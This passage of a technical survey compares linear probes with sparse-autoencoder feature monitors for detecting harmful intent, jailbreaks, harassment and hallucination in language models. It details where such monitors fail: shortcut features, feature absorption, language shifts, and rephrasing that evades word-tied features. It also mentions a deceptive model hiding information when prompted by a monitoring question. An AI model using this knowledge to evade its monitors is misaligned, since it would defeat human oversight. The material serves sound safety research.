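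Training also does not favour the concept the engineer had in mind over another that separates the examples equally well. Suppose every harmful example involves real danger and begins with "How to", while no harmless example has either property. If the model represents the two properties as separate directions of equal strength, the regularised fit will give them equal weight, because an equal split minimises the penalty. A bread recipe that begins with "How to" will then get half the increase in score that a bomb recipe with the same opening gets. Tests on similar data cannot reveal this, because the two properties always occur together there.

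Scores for individual tokens partly show what a probe responds to. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a message from someone who had used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the message. This kind of check can explain one decision, but the engineer has to guess which word to test, and the result doesn't show how many other words have the same effect.

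Wang and colleagues had to construct new datasets to find out what their probes had learned. They had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly. When the researchers rephrased some of them to remove the characteristic wording, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. In another test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words. Much of what the probes detected was evidently phrasing and trigger words.

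These probes were trained without hard negatives, and in the main experiments they used only the last token's activations at the last layer. Better-trained probes may well rely less on such shortcuts, then. But the researchers could not have found the shortcuts by inspecting the weights. They needed a hypothesis about what the probes had learned and new text to test it, and a probe for a different task would need its own hypothesis and test text.

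## Building a monitor from a dictionary of general features

Unlike a probe's weights, a dictionary provides a set of directions that people can try to name. Building a monitor from one means finding the features relevant to the task and deciding how to combine their activation strengths.

### Training the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder works on one activation $x$ at a time. Its first part, the encoder, has a row of weights $r_i$ for each feature and computes a raw strength:

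$$p_i = r_i \cdot x + c_i$$

The encoder calculates each raw strength the same way a linear probe calculates its score, so it is like a collection of thousands or millions of linear probes without assigned questions. A sparsity rule then sets most of the raw strengths to zero, which leaves the final strengths $z_i$ (written $f_i(x)$ earlier). The decoder uses these to compute the reconstruction, a weighted sum of directions $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$.

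The simplest sparsity rule, ReLU, sets negative raw strengths to zero. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large stock of activations, with every direction $d_i$ kept at length 1. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes strengths towards zero. Neither term contains a label.

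The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. If a single feature should have a strength of 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss $(3 - z)^2 + 0.5z$ is lowest at $z = 2.75$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of the method, including several sparsity rules that separate the choice of active features from the size of their strengths. Two of these rules are common:

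- TopK keeps the $k$ largest raw strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. It keeps $p_i$ unchanged if $p_i > \theta_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalises the number of active features.

Suppose three features have raw strengths of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 on one token and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the next. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the two strongest features on each token, however weak they are. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 keeps the same two features on the first token and none on the second. This difference can affect a monitor because, under TopK, a feature can drop to zero when other features on the same token become stronger, even if its own raw strength stays the same.

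*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a TopK dictionary that reads the middle layer of GPT-4o and has 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. Dictionaries of this size can accumulate dead features, which never activate and so stop improving. OpenAI counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activation, and added a loss term that trains dead features on whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct.

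A dictionary can have a low loss without having found the concepts the model uses. Researchers can test this directly only on artificial data, where they know the true features because they created them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Recovery can also depend heavily on the sparsity setting. In an experiment on artificial data that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features with $k = 20$ but 23.4% with $k = 50$.

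### Writing descriptions for the features

Training produces numbered directions without names. To name them, researchers run the model and its dictionary over a large collection of text and record the passages where each feature is strongest. They then show these passages to a language model, with the feature's strength on each token, and ask it for a short description of the feature. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, did this for a dictionary of 131,072 features, using 20 million tokens of text and the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The descriptions include "stalking and harassment" and "instructing an AI to adopt a 'DAN' persona", a well-known jailbreak.

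These descriptions can be wrong. They are based on a feature's strongest activations. In a March 2025 critical assessment of sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. A monitor's threshold could easily fall in this weaker range. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis. A few well-chosen examples support it only weakly. The support is stronger if the description correctly predicts when the feature will activate on new text, including hard negatives, and does not fit similar features equally well.

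Smith and colleagues also question how researchers measure the readability of a whole dictionary. The usual method averages the scores of a random sample of features, which gives a feature active on one token in ten the same weight as one active on one token in a million. A dictionary can then score well even if its most active features are hard to understand. The team instead weighted each score by how often the feature was active.

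### Three kinds of feature monitor

The simplest feature monitor uses one feature and a threshold. The engineer finds a feature with a suitable description. The monitor then takes that feature's highest strength across the tokens of a text and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

A monitor built this way depends on the dictionary having a feature that closely matches what the monitor is meant to detect. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matched written queries to features and compared the results with a baseline that did not use a dictionary. For prompts that ask for a summary, the best match was a feature for summarisation requests, which scored 0.902 against the baseline's 0.403. For prompts that ask for a fictional story, the best match was a broader feature for creative writing requests, which scored 0.110 against the baseline's 0.719.

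Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent with a single feature. Their data included harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that quoted a harmful request only to ask how many words it contained. No single feature could separate the harmful from the harmless prompts, even in the training data. They suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, or that it may do so but the dictionary failed to learn that concept.

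A k-sparse probe combines several features. Kantamneni and colleagues start with labelled examples and calculate, for each feature, the difference between its mean strength on positive examples and its mean strength on negative ones:

$$g_i = \left| \bar{z}_i^{\,+} - \bar{z}_i^{\,-} \right|$$

They kept the $k$ features with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to their strengths. They used 16 features for a probe that was easy to read and 128 for accuracy. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues needed about 20 features to fit the training data.

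The difference between means favours features that activate strongly. A feature that averages 8 on harmful texts and 7 on harmless ones has a difference of 1. One that averages 0.5 on harmful texts and is never active on harmless ones has a difference of 0.5, although it may be the better warning sign. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing how often a feature is active in each group, on a log-odds scale. A feature active in 1% of harmful prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones scores 4.6, whereas one active in 60% and 50% scores 0.4.

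However, their measure is very broad. It counted 54,390 features as related to safety, or 70% of all the features active on one set of harmful prompts. The fifty highest-scoring features included one for biological weapons and one for pedicures. When the team had a language model judge the features by their written descriptions instead, it selected only 8,718 of those active on the same prompts. Most of the features chosen by frequency therefore had descriptions that the model did not consider related to safety.

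The third kind of monitor starts with many features and lets a regularised classifier choose among them. It first pools each feature separately over the tokens, usually by taking the maximum, so that every text has one value per feature. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind, with data from 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. It divides each feature's strengths by their typical size, so that features with large strengths have no automatic advantage. It then fits a weight $u_i$ for each feature by minimising

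$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n s_n}\right) + \lambda \left[ 0.9 \sum_i |u_i| + 0.05 \sum_i u_i^2 \right]$$

where $s_n$ is the score of prompt $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The first part is the usual logistic loss. The penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier selects its features while it fits them. The squared penalty tends to spread weight across features that are active together, which makes the selection less arbitrary. The paper chooses $\lambda$ by validation AUROC and prefers the classifier with fewer features when two are almost equally accurate.

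### Which steps still need labels

All three monitors can share one dictionary, but they use labels in different places.

| Step | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | None |
| Describing the features | None |
| Choosing one feature by its description | None, but checking the choice takes labelled examples |
| Choosing $k$ features by their class means | Positive and negative examples |
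| Fitting weights to several features | Positive and negative examples |
| Setting a threshold for a given false-positive rate | Harmless examples |
| Measuring how many real cases the monitor catches | Positive examples |

In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) measured how much labels help with choosing features. They trained small classifiers to identify the topic of each token in a model's reply, out of seven topics such as law, finance and healthcare. The classifiers used 150 features from each of ten layers. With one method, which needs no labels, they chose the features with the largest total strength. With another, they chose the features whose mean strength differed most between topics, relative to how much their strength varied within a topic.

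On Gemma 3 1B, the smaller of two models, it made little difference whether features were selected with or without labels. On Gemma 3 4B, one type of classifier scored 87.4 when features were selected without labels and 96.4 when they were selected with them. The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed and wrongly labelled tokens and has a maximum of 100. Selecting features by their strength, without labels, can evidently leave out the ones a task needs. The classifiers that used this method still needed topic labels to fit their weights, so the comparison doesn't show what a monitor can do without any labels.

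*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains a monitor without harmful examples. It fits both the dictionary and the detection methods to about 206,000 activations from safe text, and treats departures from the safe pattern as suspicious. But somebody still has to establish that the training text is safe. Such a monitor may also react to text that is unusual but harmless, and measuring how often this happens requires labelled tests.

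### What the dictionary loses and a probe can use

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. The activation is then exactly

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with a probe's weights $w$ gives

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

The constant and the sum over features appeared in the previous section. The last term is the error's contribution to the score, which no feature accounts for.

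Suppose activations have four entries and a dictionary has three features, whose directions are $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$. Let $b = (0,0,0,0.5)$ and let the probe's weights be $w = (1,-1,0.5,2)$. A harmful text has the activation $(2,1,2,1.5)$ and a harmless one has $(2,1,2,-0.5)$. Both texts have feature strengths of 2, 1 and 2, but their errors are $(0,0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0,-1)$.

| Part of the score | Harmful text | Harmless text |
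|---|---|---|
| Constant, $w \cdot b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1, "laboratory equipment" | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Feature 2, "school lessons" | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 × −1 = −1 |
| Feature 3, "step-by-step instructions" | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Error, $w \cdot e$ | 2 | −2 |
| Total, $w \cdot x$ | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 3, the probe flags only the harmful text. A feature monitor receives the same three strengths for both texts, so it must give them the same score, whatever its weights. Real dictionaries have many more features than the activation has entries, but they can lose information in the same way.

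Smith and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. These probes were significantly worse than ordinary ones at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Both kinds of probe can use every entry of their input vector, so the difference can't come from restricting a monitor to a few features. The likely explanation is that the reconstruction error contains information about harmful intent.

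The share of variance that a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much a particular probe would lose. In some models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values, and almost all the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary can explain most of the variance by reproducing that direction well and the others poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. A probe for a specific danger could easily depend on those other directions. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the rest by 33.9%, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

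### Is a feature monitor only a restricted linear probe?

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post argued that the comparison was unfair to dictionaries because features contain less information than the activations and are "basically linear". A monitor built on features, the commenter reasoned, can therefore learn only a subset of the functions a linear probe can learn.

A monitor that applies weights $v$ to the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$ has the score $v \cdot \hat{x} = v \cdot x - v \cdot e$, where $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The term $v \cdot x$ is the score of a linear probe with the same weights, so the two monitors give almost the same score when the error is small.

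A monitor that applies a threshold to a single JumpReLU feature is exactly a linear probe whose weights come from the dictionary's encoder instead of from labelled examples. The feature's strength exceeds a threshold $\tau \geq 0$ only when its raw strength $r_i \cdot x + c_i$ exceeds both $\tau$ and the feature's own threshold $\theta_i$. Taking the maximum over tokens doesn't change this, because an ordinary probe can use the same pooling rule.

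A monitor that combines several dictionary features can make distinctions that a linear probe can't. Suppose one direction in the activations runs from threats at −2, through neutral language at 0, to flattery at +2, and an engineer wants to detect both threats and flattery as manipulation. A linear probe's score at 0 is always the average of its scores at −2 and +2, so it can't rank both kinds of manipulation above neutral language. A dictionary could have one feature that activates above +1 and another, pointing the opposite way, that activates below −1. A classifier that gives each feature a weight of 1 scores both kinds of manipulation at 2 and neutral language at 0.

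If two features have opposite directions, a monitor on the reconstruction must give them opposite weights. A classifier on the features can set each weight independently. With the dictionary of 131,072 features that Li and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier has one weight per feature, compared with 4,096 weights for a linear probe.

A monitor that pools each feature separately over the tokens can also separate texts that a linear probe cannot. Suppose there are three texts of two tokens each. In the first, one token is about a virus and the other is about how to spread it. In the second, both tokens are about a virus, and in the third, both are about spreading something. If each concept has its own feature, with strength 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere, adding the two features' maxima gives the texts scores of 2, 1 and 1. A linear probe with maximum pooling gives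 the first text the same score as the higher-scoring of the other two. With mean pooling, the first text scores halfway between them. Neither probe can flag the first text alone.

More complex probes can also overcome this limit. MultiMax, one of the Gemini designs, adds up several maxima, so it can detect two pieces of evidence on different tokens. The encoder computes features from the activations, so the features contain no additional information. A sufficiently flexible classifier on the raw activations could reproduce any feature monitor. The dictionary can therefore help only by making a useful function easier to find, especially from few examples.

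Marks argues that even if a dictionary split activations into readable concepts with nothing missing, sparse probes might still generalise no better than ordinary ones. Expecting them to do better also requires assuming that classifiers work more reliably on new data when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. Marks considers it a fairer test of interpretability to have people decide which features a classifier may use, based on what the features mean.

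### Why the training text matters

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training allocates them where they reduce the average loss most. Suppose a feature for a rare laboratory technique would reduce the squared error by 10 on one token in a million, an average of 0.00001 per token. A feature for a common punctuation pattern might reduce it by only 0.1, but on one token in a hundred, an average of 0.001 per token. Training would favour the punctuation feature because its average benefit is 100 times larger, even though a biosecurity monitor would have no use for it.

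Including more biology text in the training data changes this. If the technique occurred a hundred times as often, the two features would have equal benefits. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling improves a dictionary's coverage of rare concepts. It also makes the dictionary slightly less general, because somebody has to decide in advance which subjects deserve extra text. Choosing subjects takes far less work than labelling examples, but people can overlook a danger when they do it, as they can when choosing probes.

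Conversations also differ from the web pages and books that dictionaries are usually trained on. Google DeepMind's original dictionaries for its Gemma chat models were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without replies from the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that this had hurt their feature monitors, so they tried training new dictionaries on real chats and fine-tuning the existing ones on them. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between sparse probes and ordinary linear probes, so the missing chat data was evidently only part of the problem. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

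*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how well a dictionary for Gemma reconstructs the direction associated with refusing a request before and after the dictionary is fine-tuned on chat data. The original dictionary's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction (an angle of about 31 degrees). After fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.98 (about 11 degrees). The two dictionaries scored very similarly on general measures of reconstruction quality, so those measures would not have revealed the difference.

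Li and colleagues adapted a dictionary to safety in general. They trained an existing dictionary for layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B on another 654 million tokens. Half came from 51 public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and safety dialogues. The other half was general text, which presumably helped the dictionary keep its existing abilities. The explained variance on safety text rose from 0.730 to 0.843, so the unexplained part shrank by about 42%. On general text, the explained variance barely changed, from 0.756 to 0.760.

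The adapted dictionary had new safety-related features, including ones for money laundering, Ponzi schemes and prompts that tell a model to bypass its content policies. But many existing features had changed direction during training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to their original directions. A feature number no longer reliably referred to the same concept, so the team had to write new descriptions for the whole dictionary. A monitor that relied on particular features of the old dictionary would also need checking.

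The team used the adapted dictionary to choose training examples that teach a language model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Using it instead of the original dictionary raised the overall score by 0.88 points for one language model and lowered it by 2.93 for another. Better reconstruction of safety text therefore did not consistently help, even with the task the team had adapted the dictionary for. The team did not build a monitor from the adapted dictionary, so its value for monitoring is unknown. A fair evaluation of such a monitor would need different test prompts, because the dictionary's training text included prompts from the team's test benchmarks.

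### When one concept has several features

A single-feature monitor works only if the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Two common problems, feature splitting and feature absorption, can prevent this.

In feature splitting, the dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. It might have separate features for ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks on websites instead of one for cyberattacks. A monitor that uses only one of these features misses the other kinds of attack. The monitor can instead raise an alarm when any of them is active, but then the false alarms add up. Five features that each flag 0.5% of harmless texts could together flag as many as 2.5%.

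Feature absorption is harder to notice. The dictionary has a general feature for cyberattacks, but it stays inactive on certain kinds of attack because a more specialised feature activates instead. Training encourages this because it reduces the number of active features. Suppose the model represents cyberattacks with a direction $g$ and phishing with a perpendicular direction $s$, both of length 1, and a phishing text has the activation $g + s$. Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. One combined phishing feature with the direction $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ reproduces the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The combined feature therefore has a lower penalty, and it uses one of TopK's $k$ places instead of two.

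The general feature then remains at zero on phishing texts. If 30 out of 100 cyberattack texts involve phishing, a monitor based on this feature misses all 30 at any threshold above zero. The feature's description can still look correct, because the texts that activate it most strongly are all about cyberattacks. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

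A linear probe does not have this problem. If its weights are $w = g$, the score decomposition gives the phishing text a score of 1 with either dictionary. With separate features, the general feature contributes 1 and the phishing feature contributes 0. With the combined feature, the contribution is $1.41 \times 0.71$, which is also 1. The information is still in the features, but a monitor has to include the phishing feature to use it. A k-sparse probe can learn to include it if its labelled examples contain enough phishing.

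A new dictionary may also lack the feature that an existing monitor uses. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the same data from different random starting points, and only 44% to 68% of the features had a close match in another run.

Newer training methods are designed to reduce these problems. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that a small group of its features can reconstruct the activation without the rest, which add detail. A specialised phishing feature outside the group can't contribute to that first reconstruction, so training encourages the group's general cyberattack feature to stay active on phishing text. Smith and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about sparse autoencoders, think this substantially reduces absorption.

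*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) addresses features that change too much from one token to the next. Standard training treats every token separately, and many of the resulting features follow details such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. The paper adds a loss term that encourages a small group of features to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens and different strengths on tokens from unrelated texts. Sparse probes with 1 to 20 features identified the subject of a text significantly better with these dictionaries than with Matryoshka and other standard ones, with little or no loss on grammatical labels. These dictionaries could suit monitors that look for a subject or an intention running through a whole passage, because a writer can easily avoid a feature tied to one particular word by rephrasing.

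## Accuracy compared across many labelled tasks

If a dictionary separates an activation into the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on the dictionary's features should learn a new task from fewer or worse labels than one trained on the raw activation. Researchers can test this by training both classifiers on the same labelled examples and comparing them on new ones. Three such comparisons from 2025 reached different conclusions.

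### Do features add anything to the usual methods?

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 113 datasets. In each one, texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens are labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a message is spam or a piece of code is Python. They read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They chose that layer because ordinary probes did best there, which may have given those probes a small advantage.

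The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They trained k-sparse probes on the dictionary features, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and ranged in size from about 16,000 to a million features.

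Simply reporting the best test score of each group would favour the group with more entries. The team instead imagined a practitioner who fits every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it. If $M$ is the set of ordinary methods and $S$ the set of k-sparse probes, the value of the dictionary is

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best}(M \cup S)\big) - A_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best}(M)\big)$$

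where $A_{\text{test}}$ is the test AUROC and "best" means best on the validation data. The gain can be negative. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.91 in the test, while a k-sparse probe scores 0.93 and 0.90. The practitioner picks the k-sparse probe and loses 0.01.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would have picked a k-sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The team had not expected much benefit with so many good labels, so they made the conditions harder in three ways:

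- They cut the training set, in 20 steps, from 1,024 examples to 2.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.

Features gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the practitioner chose k-sparse probes for as many as 40 datasets under some conditions. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the team broke ties in favour of the k-sparse probes. Wrong labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that test the team compared logistic regression directly with a 128-feature probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, features again brought no average improvement in these conditions, although they helped on a few datasets.

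The comparison was uneven because it used five kinds of classifier on the raw activations but only logistic regression on the features. *GateWatch* (2026), a proposal for monitors made of Boolean circuits, points out that a linear classifier on features can't express a rule such as "exactly one of these two features is active". A decision tree could express that rule. Using only logistic regression probably didn't lower the features' accuracy much, since it was also the method that most often came first on raw activations.

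A more serious limit concerns rare events. Tyagi notes that earlier studies of scarce data either reduced both classes together or stopped at about 5% positives. A safety team with three confirmed cases of deception and several thousand ordinary replies has a far lower share of positives. Tyagi's own experiments at this extreme included feature monitors, but the headline results average over the five best probes, so they don't show which kind of monitor to prefer.

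*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also provides some evidence from a single safety-relevant behaviour, sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), using probes on two Gemma-2 models. The probe on features was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but it was easier to interpret because a handful of its weights were large and the rest were near zero.

### A feature that worked only in English

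Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on eight datasets that kept the question the same but altered the test examples. Three changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used deliberately difficult versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression on raw activations generally performed better than the k-sparse probes.

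The k-sparse probes might have relied on features that matched the training labels by chance. To check, the team took three tasks on which these probes did badly and had o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rank the top eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the original drop, so irrelevant features could explain only a little of it.

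The larger problem was that relevant features stopped working. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. It was described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, with no language specified. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

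The dictionary's sparsity rule may make such failures worse. Suppose the encoder gives the English phrase a raw strength of 10, the French phrase 3 and unrelated text 0, and the feature's threshold is 5. The feature is then zero on both the French phrase and unrelated text, so no later step can distinguish them from this feature. A linear probe with the same weights has no threshold, so it would still rank the French phrase above unrelated text. Kantamneni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

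Choosing features by description didn't always work either. o1 ranked a feature described as responding to laboratory equipment and scientific samples last of the eight, but it scored 0.648 in French, slightly better than the living-room feature. The researchers suspect that either the description is poor or the French test set contains an accidental pattern.

### Reading one token or the whole text

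All of these results come from the last token. Anthropic's earlier work on a bioweapons classifier instead used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text (max-pooling) and found a small advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated part of their study with max-pooled features.

| Feature monitors | Ordinary probes | Datasets where features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
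| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

The rise from 2.2% to 19.6% overstates the benefit of dictionaries, because by then only the feature monitors could use the whole text. Giving the ordinary probes attention pooling removed more than half of the wins, leaving 8.7%. The counts are also small, as the three percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46.

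The Anthropic work also pooled the raw activations by taking the maximum of each entry separately. This is a poor method for raw activations because it can combine entries from different tokens into a vector the model never computed. For example, pooling $(3, -2)$ and $(-1, 4)$ gives $(3, 4)$. The method suits features better because each one is supposed to mean something on its own. Attention pooling avoids the problem because it scores whole activations.

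The effect of pooling varied between datasets. On one hate-speech dataset, the ordinary last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.788 for the best pooled feature monitor and 0.812 for the attention-pooled probe. On a set of questions about physical common sense, the best feature monitor scored 0.854 at the last token but only 0.790 with pooling, while the attention-pooled probe scored 0.903. Pooling may have hurt the features there, possibly because the model has to read a whole answer before it is clear whether it makes physical sense, whereas hateful words can appear anywhere in a message.

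Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage for features. They looked for jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in five languages, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each text they added up every feature's strength over all tokens, then recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression used the complete list of ones and zeros, with no prior selection of features. On the toxicity data its F1 score was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1.)

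However, the probe on raw activations read only the last token, while the probe on features read the whole text. The experiment therefore can't show whether the features or the additional tokens produced the improvement. The results of Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that reading more tokens could account for much of it.

Two further details weaken the claim. In their comparison of layers, Gallifant and colleagues used one baseline for raw activations, the average of three models' best results. Features from the 9-billion-parameter models were therefore compared partly with activations from the smaller model. In the multilingual tests, the complete feature set had the highest peak scores, but a short list of features chosen by their difference in means had a higher average score and varied less. The average would matter more to a team that can't try every layer and setting.

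Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting feature strengths to ones and zeros, using the same threshold of 1, and it made their monitors worse. They pooled by maximum instead of by sum and used 128 features instead of all of them, so this wasn't an exact replication.

### Moderation and hallucination on GPT-4o

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used a far larger model, a snapshot of GPT-4o. Their dictionary for this model had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and a further 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

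The comparison covered four tasks. The first two were to detect harassment and to detect violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled. The third was to detect when GPT-4o had hallucinated, meaning it had answered an obscure factual question incorrectly. The fourth was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

The team's feature monitor was a k-sparse probe that used the maximum value of each of 1,000 features over the text. It beat an ordinary last-token probe on harassment, violence and hallucination. With all the training data, 10 features were enough for competitive accuracy on harassment, and a person could read through that many.

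Sentiment was the exception, with the max-pooled monitor doing worse than the last-token probe when there were few labels. Using only the dictionary features from the last token improved the monitor, so pooling caused the problem. GPT-4o's activations at the last token apparently contained most of the evidence about the review's sentiment, and the other tokens mainly added noise.

For the hallucination task, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore has the same label, and a classifier could score well by recognising the kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about a particular reply. No question appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier could not rely on memorising individual questions, but it could still learn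 the general types.

The method they recommend most strongly is prompted probing, which needs no dictionary. The engineer adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the final token. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar appended question for biological weapons. Prompted probing was generally the best method when labels were scarce, and about as good as the feature monitor when labels were plentiful.

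Putting each question after the passage limits the extra computation when there are many questions, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that work. For a 1,000-token passage and ten 40-token questions, the model processes 1,400 extra tokens. If each question also came before the passage, the model would have to reprocess the passage for every question, which takes more than 10,000 tokens. Putting the question only after the passage lost little accuracy.

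The engineer can also skip the probe and measure how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as its answer. This needs no labels and was a good starting point, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough training data. The difference was largest for hallucination. GPT-4o's activations evidently contained information about its errors that it didn't use well when asked about them directly.

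Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question and the pooling have similar effects. The question causes the model to concentrate the information it has computed about violence in the final token, while max-pooling collects that information directly from wherever it appears. This would explain why combining prompted probing with features gave no substantial further gain.

For both harassment and violence, they also tested transfer between English and other languages and between conversations and single messages. Compared with a last-token probe of equal accuracy on familiar text, the feature monitor did worse on unfamiliar text in two of the four tests. Both involved training on English and testing on other languages, the same kind of change that made the living-room feature fail. Prompted probing matched or beat the last-token probe in all four tests.

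These tests don't measure one possible risk of adding a monitoring question, which is that a model whose training had rewarded deception might treat it as a cue to hide something. Monitors that read only the activations from the original exchange can't give the model that cue. Tillman and Mossing think the good hallucination results make this problem unlikely for now, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to deceive its monitor.

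Their evidence is also limited, despite the size of the model. The harassment test set had 149 positive passages, so small differences in AUROC could be due to chance. They mention, without a formal comparison, that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best methods. Most importantly, their ordinary probes used the last token, a maximum or an average. None used attention pooling, which had cut the features' advantage by more than half in the larger study.

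### Why the results conflict

| Study | Language model | Feature monitor | Ordinary probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 or 128 features, mostly at the last token | Last token, later attention pooling | Features rarely won |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | All features, summed and reduced to 0 or 1 | Last token | Features had the best peak scores |
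| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | 1,000 features, maximum over the text | Last token | Features won, except on sentiment with few labels |

The quality of the ordinary probe is the best-supported explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and datasets fixed. In both studies that favour features, the feature-based monitor read the whole text while the probe read only one token.

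Something besides the weak baseline seems to have helped the features on GPT-4o. Even against last-token probes, max-pooled features won on only 19.6% of datasets in the larger study. If Tillman and Mossing's four tasks were independent draws with that chance of success, features would win three or more of them less than 3% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the tasks were not random draws. Moderation passages are often hundreds of tokens long, and the offensive part can be anywhere in them, which suits max-pooling.

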